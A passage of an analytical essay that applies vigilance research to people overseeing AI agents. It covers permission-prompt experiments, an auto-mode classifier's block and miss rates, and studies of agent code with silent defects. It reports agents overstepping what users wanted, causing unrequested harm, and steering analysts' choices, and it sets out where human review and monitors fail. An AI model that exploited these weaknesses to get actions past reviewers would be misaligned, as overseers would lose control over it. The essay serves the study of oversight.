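Suppose an observer has a d′ of 3, and her *c* falls from 1.5 to 1.0 because signals now seem more common. Her hit rate rises from 50 to 69 percent, so she finds about seven of the ten real signals instead of five. Her false alarms rise from about 13 to 62. If a missed signal costs $10,000, a false alarm $100 and each check $2, as in the earlier payment example, planting signals costs about $5,900 and saves about $19,000. Planting would not be worthwhile if a missed signal cost only $2,000.

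This calculation assumes that all the signals look alike. If failures come in ten equally common kinds, 516 planted signals provide only about 52 of each, and each kind still makes up 0.5 percent of the items. The experiment with two letters suggests the benefit would then be smaller. People also can't plant examples of a failure that nobody has thought of.

Planted signals also let an employer measure how well people detect failures. Ten real signals are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, even if every miss eventually comes to light. With 516 planted signals and a hit rate around 70 percent, the margin of error is about four percentage points, at least for failures like those planted. Measuring the hit rate this way could reveal that a monitor has stopped checking, even if planting signals did nothing to improve detection.

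### A second reader

Two people who each miss 30 percent of signals would together miss only 9 percent if their misses were unrelated. But some signals are hard for everyone, so two people may miss the same ones. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair misses 19.5 percent. Adding a second person also adds false alarms. If each person wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless items and their errors are unrelated, the pair would flag nearly 10 percent, unless a third person settles disagreements.

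Researchers disagree about how much a second reader helps with rare targets. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 study as evidence that when one searcher missed a target, the other usually did too, while Kunar and colleagues cite it as evidence that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect. In a later experiment with simulated mammograms, pairs missed fewer cancers than single readers. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an alternative in which each person looks for a different kind of target. This reduced misses compared with having one person search for all of them.

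Chen and Howe tested whether planted signals could replace the second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Under the proposal, one person would read each image and use the time saved to read planted images, all of which would contain a target. Adding about 70 planted images for every 100 real ones raised the prevalence of targets from 4 to 44 percent. Chen and Howe told participants about the planting, as a hospital would have to.

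Students searched for letters hidden in visual noise in the first experiment and for blurred discs that imitated malignant tumours in the second. Planting led to more hits than double reading in both experiments, but in the second, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent, and sensitivity was no better. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so it could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity, but the rise in false alarms was clear.

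An employer might gain more by choosing the right first reader. In Peltier and Becker's study, students' scores on a 54-display test with frequent targets correlated 0.67 with their scores when targets were rare. Measuring detection directly at very low prevalence takes thousands of displays. In the airport trial by Buser and colleagues, differences between screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined. It isn't yet clear whether a short test would identify the best screeners, because Peltier and Becker tested students on letters.

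### An automatic first filter

Planting artificial signals makes signals more common, and an automatic filter can do the same by removing harmless items. Suppose a filter examines the same 10,000 items and flags 90 percent of the ten harmful ones and 2 percent of the 9,990 harmless ones. It passes nine harmful and about 200 harmless items to the person.

| | No remedy | 516 planted signals | Filter |
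|---|---|---|---|
| Items the person judges | 10,000 | 10,516 | 209 |
| Real harmful items among them | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Hours at sixty items an hour | 167 | 175 | 3.5 |

The filter achieves nearly the same prevalence as planting with about a fiftieth of the work, but it misses one of the ten harmful items. To make up for this, someone who would have found five of the ten without a filter must find more than five of the remaining nine, a hit rate above 56 percent. That seems achievable when harmful items are over forty times as common, though the harmless items that the filter flags are likely to be the most suspicious-looking ones, which makes them harder to judge.

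The filter needs to remove most of the harmless items. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick out whatever looked most like the target in every picture, whether or not a target was present, and this greatly reduced misses. But when other researchers then asked people to decide whether each item picked out was a real target, the low-prevalence effect returned. Every picture had supplied one item, so real targets were as rare in the second decision as in the first.

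A filter can also cause complacency. The person may stop checking unflagged items, even if they are free to check them. This is reasonable by Moray's standard while the filter works as expected. Only one of the 9,791 unflagged items is harmful. If a missed item costs $10,000 and a check catches half of them, checking an unflagged item saves about 50 cents on average but costs $2.

The danger is that the filter could get worse without anyone noticing. If it flagged only half of the harmful items, five would get past it instead of one, but the total number flagged would fall only from about 209 to 205. Occasionally checking unflagged items wouldn't help much, because only about one in 2,000 would be harmful.

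Planting known harmful items before the filter would reveal the problem much sooner. A filter that works as expected should flag about 45 of 50 planted items, and the degraded one only about 25. Those 45 would also raise the share of harmful items among those the person reviews from 4 to about 21 percent. Raising prevalence takes far fewer planted items when a filter has removed most of the harmless ones.

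People seem less likely to become complacent about the flagged items, because about 96 percent of the flags are false alarms. Seeing so many may instead lead them to dismiss flags too readily.

### Giving people a reason to distrust the machine

Remedies for complacency have to change how people treat the machine. One remedy is to vary the machine's reliability. In the three-task flight simulation, people eventually caught over 80 percent of failures when reliability alternated, and far fewer when it stayed constant.

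But deliberately making a good system less reliable leaves more faults for the person to catch. The alternating automation left an average of 4.5 every ten minutes, compared with two for the constant, more reliable version. A person who catches 80 percent of 4.5 faults misses 0.9. With the more reliable version, a person who caught only 55 percent would miss the same number. Degrading a system that is 99.9 percent reliable would be much harder to justify.

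Giving the work back to people for short periods doesn't change how well the automation performs. Parasuraman and two colleagues reported in 1996 that people were better at detecting automation failures after ten minutes of monitoring the gauges manually. During those ten minutes people dealt with all sixteen faults themselves, so the benefit might come as much from frequent signals or a change of routine as from reduced trust in the automation. The method is also unsuitable for work that the machine does more safely than people can.

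Another option is to let people experience failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this with their simulated life-support system. Participants who had seen the diagnostic aid fail in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Similarly, people in the air traffic control experiment responded faster to their aid's second failure than to its first.

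Trainers need to make the failures obvious. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound study did not realize that their AI had got worse. Trainers also need to say how often failures will occur on the job, so that people don't start out expecting too many.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The remedies with the strongest evidence come first in the ranking below. The order is a judgement, because few experiments have compared one remedy with another.

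| Remedy | Effect it treats | Strength of evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts and planted signals | Low-prevalence effect | Several experiments, including some with professionals | More false alarms on difficult tasks, and little help with unfamiliar signals |
| Breaks and rotation | Vigilance decrement | Good in the laboratory, but little or no gain where people hardly decline | Time or extra staff |
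| Feedback about performance | Vigilance decrement | Good for Mackworth's task | Can worsen the low-prevalence effect if given after every item |
| A second reader | Low-prevalence effect, and lapses by one reader | Mixed | Twice the work |
| False feedback | Low-prevalence effect | Usually raises hits | Deception and more false alarms |
| Failures in training, manual periods and varying automation | Automation complacency | A few small laboratory experiments | Training time, or poorer work by the machine or its substitute |
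| Rewards and appeals | Low-prevalence effect | Conflicting | Cheap, but unreliable |
| An automatic filter | Low-prevalence effect | A calculation, not a trial | Loses some signals and may cause complacency |

The evidence is thinnest for automation complacency, the effect that most directly concerns people who monitor reliable machines. Planted failures might reduce it too, if they look like the machine's own mistakes and people learn immediately which ones they missed. They would make failures more common, interrupt a monotonous watch and show the monitor that unchecked work can be wrong. The experiments on planted signals have tested only the first of these benefits, because participants in all of them searched without a machine's help.

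## What does this predict for people asked to catch rare errors by AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. People oversee agents mainly by answering permission prompts, which ask them to approve a single action before it runs, or by reviewing the finished work. Either way, they are looking for occasional errors in work that is mostly fine, but the job otherwise differs a good deal from the Clock Test.

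### How the work compares with a watch

| | Clock Test | Permission prompts | Review of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | One jump a second | The person's own, but the agent is waiting | The person's own |
| Time in view | A moment | Until the person answers | As long as the person likes |
| Prevalence | About 1 in 150 | Perhaps 1 in 100 | Varies with the agent and the task |
| Feedback | None | Mostly about needless refusals | Late, if it comes at all |
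| Other tasks | None | Usually the person's own work | Usually the person's own work |
| Visibility of the error | Easy to see | Depends on understanding the command | Often hidden unless the person tests for it |

The pace of permission prompts and the time they stay in view are reassuring. Like a mammogram, a prompt stays on the screen until the person decides, so brief lapses in attention should matter little.

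That holds only if people take the time they need, and an agent that has asked for permission does nothing until it gets an answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company OpenAI, says that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for approval. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at Anthropic, another AI company, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half of the working week. People under that pressure may answer quickly, and airport screeners' detection fell most when they worked fast.

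OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how often a reviewer should refuse an action. Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 instead and refused seven. If those seven were the dangerous ones, about 1 percent of approval requests deserved a refusal. The real share could be higher or lower, because the reviewing agent also makes mistakes, and the researchers offer the figures only as an illustration.

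People who review an AI agent's actions get feedback as lopsided as baggage screeners do. They soon find out if they refuse an action needlessly, because the agent stops or asks again, but they may not find out if they approve a harmful one. This could make them increasingly reluctant to refuse.

Eight of the twelve participants in a study of a web-browsing agent wanted to leave it running while they worked on something else (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). Even people who watch the agent can have their attention divided. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, reports that participants had to split their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and four admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent selected.

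AI agents' errors differ most from the signals in a traditional vigilance task in how hard they are to see. Anyone watching Mackworth's clock could see the hand make a double jump, but a person reviewing an agent's commands can spot a dangerous one only if they understand what it does. A mistake in a finished program may not show until somebody runs the program on an input that triggers it.

### What the three effects predict

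If the vigilance decrement affects people checking AI agents, the share of errors they catch should fall as a session goes on. The fall should be small among people who take their time and larger among those who answer quickly, and a break should reverse it.

The low-prevalence effect predicts that people who know from experience that dangerous actions are rare will miss them even in the first few prompts. When dangerous actions are common, people should catch a far larger share of them, but also refuse more harmless actions.

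Automation complacency should depend partly on what people think of the agent. They will probably check more closely after it has visibly failed, and less closely after a run of successes or when they have other work to do. They will probably also catch more errors in a command from a source they have no reason to trust than in the same command from the agent.

None of the three effects explains why a person misses an error they could not have recognized. Rest or a warning should not help such a person, but training or a better way to test the work should.

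### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports the largest relevant experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

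The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic ran the same commands past its "auto mode" classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

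A vigilance decrement can explain very few of the misses. If the testers had refused 17 percent of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 and missed 874. They actually missed 910, so about 96 percent of the misses would have happened even if nobody had got worse with time on task.

Even the fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to interpret, because Anthropic says only that the dangerous command came "partway through each session", not how it chose the moment. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts. If Anthropic placed the command after a certain amount of time, or halfway through each session, these hurried testers would make up much of the group that had already seen fifty prompts. That group would then catch the command less often even if no individual had become less vigilant. To rule this out, Anthropic would have had to choose the prompt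 number at random in advance and count the testers who never reached it.

The classifier's steady performance is evidence against the alternative explanation that the late commands were more obscure than the early ones. If they had been, the classifier would probably have missed more of them too.

If the fall is real, time alone seems an unlikely cause, because the fall is much larger than the decline among mammogram readers or airport screeners, who also controlled their own pace. Over those fifty prompts, the testers also learned that the prompts in this study were harmless, which would make them need a stronger reason to refuse one. They also saw the agent do nothing wrong, which would make them complacent. Either effect could occur without tiredness.

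The low catch rate at the start of a session needs another explanation, and there are several candidates.

Rarity is one factor. Testers who use coding agents at work already know that dangerous prompts are unusual, much as experienced pilots know they will seldom have to step in during a monitoring task. But rarity alone usually doesn't lower detection to 17 percent. Wolfe's volunteers still found 70 percent of the tools at 1 percent prevalence, and even the busiest students in the single-failure study noticed 42 percent of the failures.

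Habit is another possible explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite research in which people paid less attention to computer security warnings after seeing many of them. Someone who has clicked through thousands of such warnings would bring the habit to their first prompt from an AI agent. An experimenter could separate habit from rarity by changing how the prompt looks, which should interrupt the habit without giving people reason to think that dangerous commands have become common.

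The testers may also have lacked the skill to recognize the danger. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, and these could be quite different groups. The catch rate is the share of dangerous commands that people read multiplied by the share of those they recognize as dangerous. A group that reads 15 percent of prompts and recognizes nine dangerous commands in ten will catch 13.5 percent, and a group that reads everything but recognizes only about one in seven will catch about the same share. The two groups would need different remedies. Showing people the same commands again afterwards and asking which are dangerous would help tell the two problems apart. The mammography researchers ran this kind of test with their radiologists, but Anthropic reports none.

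It also gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion.

### How far the result applies to real work

The files weren't the testers' own, and as far as they knew, a wrong approval had no consequences for them. By Moray's standard, someone paid to finish a coding task in a disposable environment may be right not to study each prompt. People working on their own code have more to lose and may well check more. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

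Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the experiment to justify replacing permission prompts with the classifier by default, and it reports that business customers who made the switch complete about 25 percent more code changes. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the company's earlier account is useful context. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and concedes that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people at work do catch some of them.

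Claude Code's usage figures are weak evidence that people approve permission prompts by reflex. Users approve 97 percent of the prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are approving by reflex. But if only about 1 percent of prompts deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve about 99 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work, which shows that they are willing to say no, but not that they read plans more carefully than prompts. Users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach.

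Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. The stakes in these sessions were real, but users had chosen which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

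Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan whose results are consistent with the main experiment. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under different approval systems. When the agent overstepped its authority, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

A browser game gives a rough idea of what happens when threats are common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. This is nearly five times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. But the players knew they were looking for threats, had chosen to play, and saw different commands. Some also caught threats by refusing nearly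 everything. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players also missed more threats towards the end of a run, which Wauters thinks might reflect stress as time ran out.

### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic's figures also show how the testers and the classifier did on the same commands.

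| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. These commands therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which is a common problem with second readers. The comparison is unfair to human review in general, because these testers were catching very little. A careful expert might have caught many of the 116. Still, an employer who uses a person to back up an automatic filter should measure how many of the filter's misses that person catches.

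### People who checked and still missed the error

Permission prompts make it easy not to look, but Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who did. They asked 36 participants to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

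Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39 percent), although they checked beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 cases. The researchers traced where each of the 43 failures occurred.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the automatic check | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
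| Produced a result that revealed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. To catch the defect, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking that the balance was zero.

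Rarity cannot explain why participants missed silent defects, because a third of the tasks contained one and another third failed openly. Time on task cannot explain the misses either, because participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in their first three tasks and 51 percent in their last three.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants did extra checking in about 91 percent of cases in both rounds, but they recognized far more of the defects in the second. This is consistent with feedback about misses helping, but every participant received feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

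More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects also varied in difficulty, and participants fixed between 8 and 75 percent of them depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39 percent is a poor guide to other work.

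Participants seldom knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent on a task was a better indicator of failure than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

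How many of these failures count as complacency depends on the definition. Only the six cases with no extra checking look like a plain failure to check. The 23 with only general checks might count as complacency if the participants could have devised a better test but trusted the agent too much to bother, but not if they lacked the skill to think of one. The last three rows of the table mostly show reasoning errors by people who were working on the problem.

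The study also offers a small test of whether a visible failure makes people check more. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people alert and that a single success was enough to undo it. But people who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 39 percent. If alertness had merely worn off, detection should have fallen only to about that level. Only six people had a correct task in between, and chance may have produced much of the gap.

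Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar failures with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent. In one task, participants used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right answer.

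In a later study, they built a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged finished answers, half of which were wrong, using either this display or the original one. Accuracy was 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the old, too small a difference to mean much. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but the new one made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

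People often explained these mistakes by saying that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. They had judged the agent's steps, which were sensible, and missed a detail it got wrong. Neither long monitoring nor rare errors can explain the mistakes, because each judgement took about four minutes and half of the answers were wrong.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Starting from Bainbridge, they argue that people who hand work to an agent get less practice at it and know less about what is going on, so they become less able to judge the agent's work. The agent also produces more than they can read, and its designers expect them to supervise it while pursuing their own goals. Overseers who are tired and no longer following the work then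 approve things they have not properly examined.

Training could also create a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If a developer treats careless approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour whatever gets them, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would then make users even more careless. Proposed remedies include breaks, rotation, planted errors, regular practice without AI, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's.

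The part of the argument about current design is well supported. Dangerous commands rarely appear in permission prompts, people review the prompts while doing other work, and they get little feedback about what they miss. Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands under those conditions.

A separate claim is that oversight damages people's abilities. Only losing a skill is lasting degradation, because the skill has to be relearned, whereas a tired person recovers after a rest and a person who has stopped checking can start again. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for this claim comes from people using AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and from users' own reports of feeling less engaged. This evidence doesn't measure how months of supervising an agent affect a person's ability to find its errors. In the programming study, people who often delegated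 work to agents were no worse at finding defects than those who seldom did. The study is weak evidence because it had only 36 participants and no random assignment, but it doesn't support the claim. A proper test would randomly assign people to supervise agents or do the work themselves for several months, then give both groups the same errors to find.

The feedback loop is so far only a possibility, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as one. It depends on developers treating approvals as evidence of quality, but they could first check a sample of approved actions independently. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, likewise advise against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

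Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize. The distinction is fair, but people also learned to supervise autopilots, imperfectly, with the help of training and assigned roles. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that better displays will solve the problem, arguing that people seldom study explanations in detail and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. The results with Magentic-UI support this argument. Their own remedies need the same scrutiny, because recording a view first did not help the physicians who judged heart sounds with a failing AI.

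One can also accept that people are getting worse at checking and still favour more reliable agents, because the outcome that matters is how many harmful actions get through.

### Which predictions hold?

| Prediction | Effect | Evidence from work with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rates fall during a session | Vigilance decrement | A fall in the 1,053-tester experiment, with other possible causes |
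| The fall is larger at a fast pace, and a break reverses it | Vigilance decrement | Untested |
| Catch rates are low from the start if danger is rare, and higher if it is common | Low-prevalence effect | Consistent with the tester experiment and the game, but nobody has varied prevalence alone |
| People refuse fewer harmless actions when danger is rare | Low-prevalence effect | Untested |
| A visible failure leads to closer checking | Automation complacency | Small and inconsistent results |
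| People catch more when they distrust the source, and less when they are busy | Automation complacency | Interviews and surveys only |

One experiment could test most of these predictions. Participants would see the same dangerous commands at randomly chosen points, among either many dangerous commands or very few. Half would believe that the commands came from an established agent, and half that they came from an untried one. At the end, everyone would judge the commands again without time pressure, to show which they could recognize. With about 105 people seeing a dangerous command early and 105 seeing it late, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 17 to 5 percent in the share who catch it.

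Some failures of oversight involve no error that a person could catch. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with an AI agent's help. Four of the analytical decisions had two defensible answers, and the researchers tossed a coin to decide which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

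More rest would not have changed this, and there were no errors to plant, because neither option was wrong. The analysts may have found the agent's arguments persuasive or simply gone along with them. When Herdağdelen and colleagues later asked the analysts for their reasons, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.
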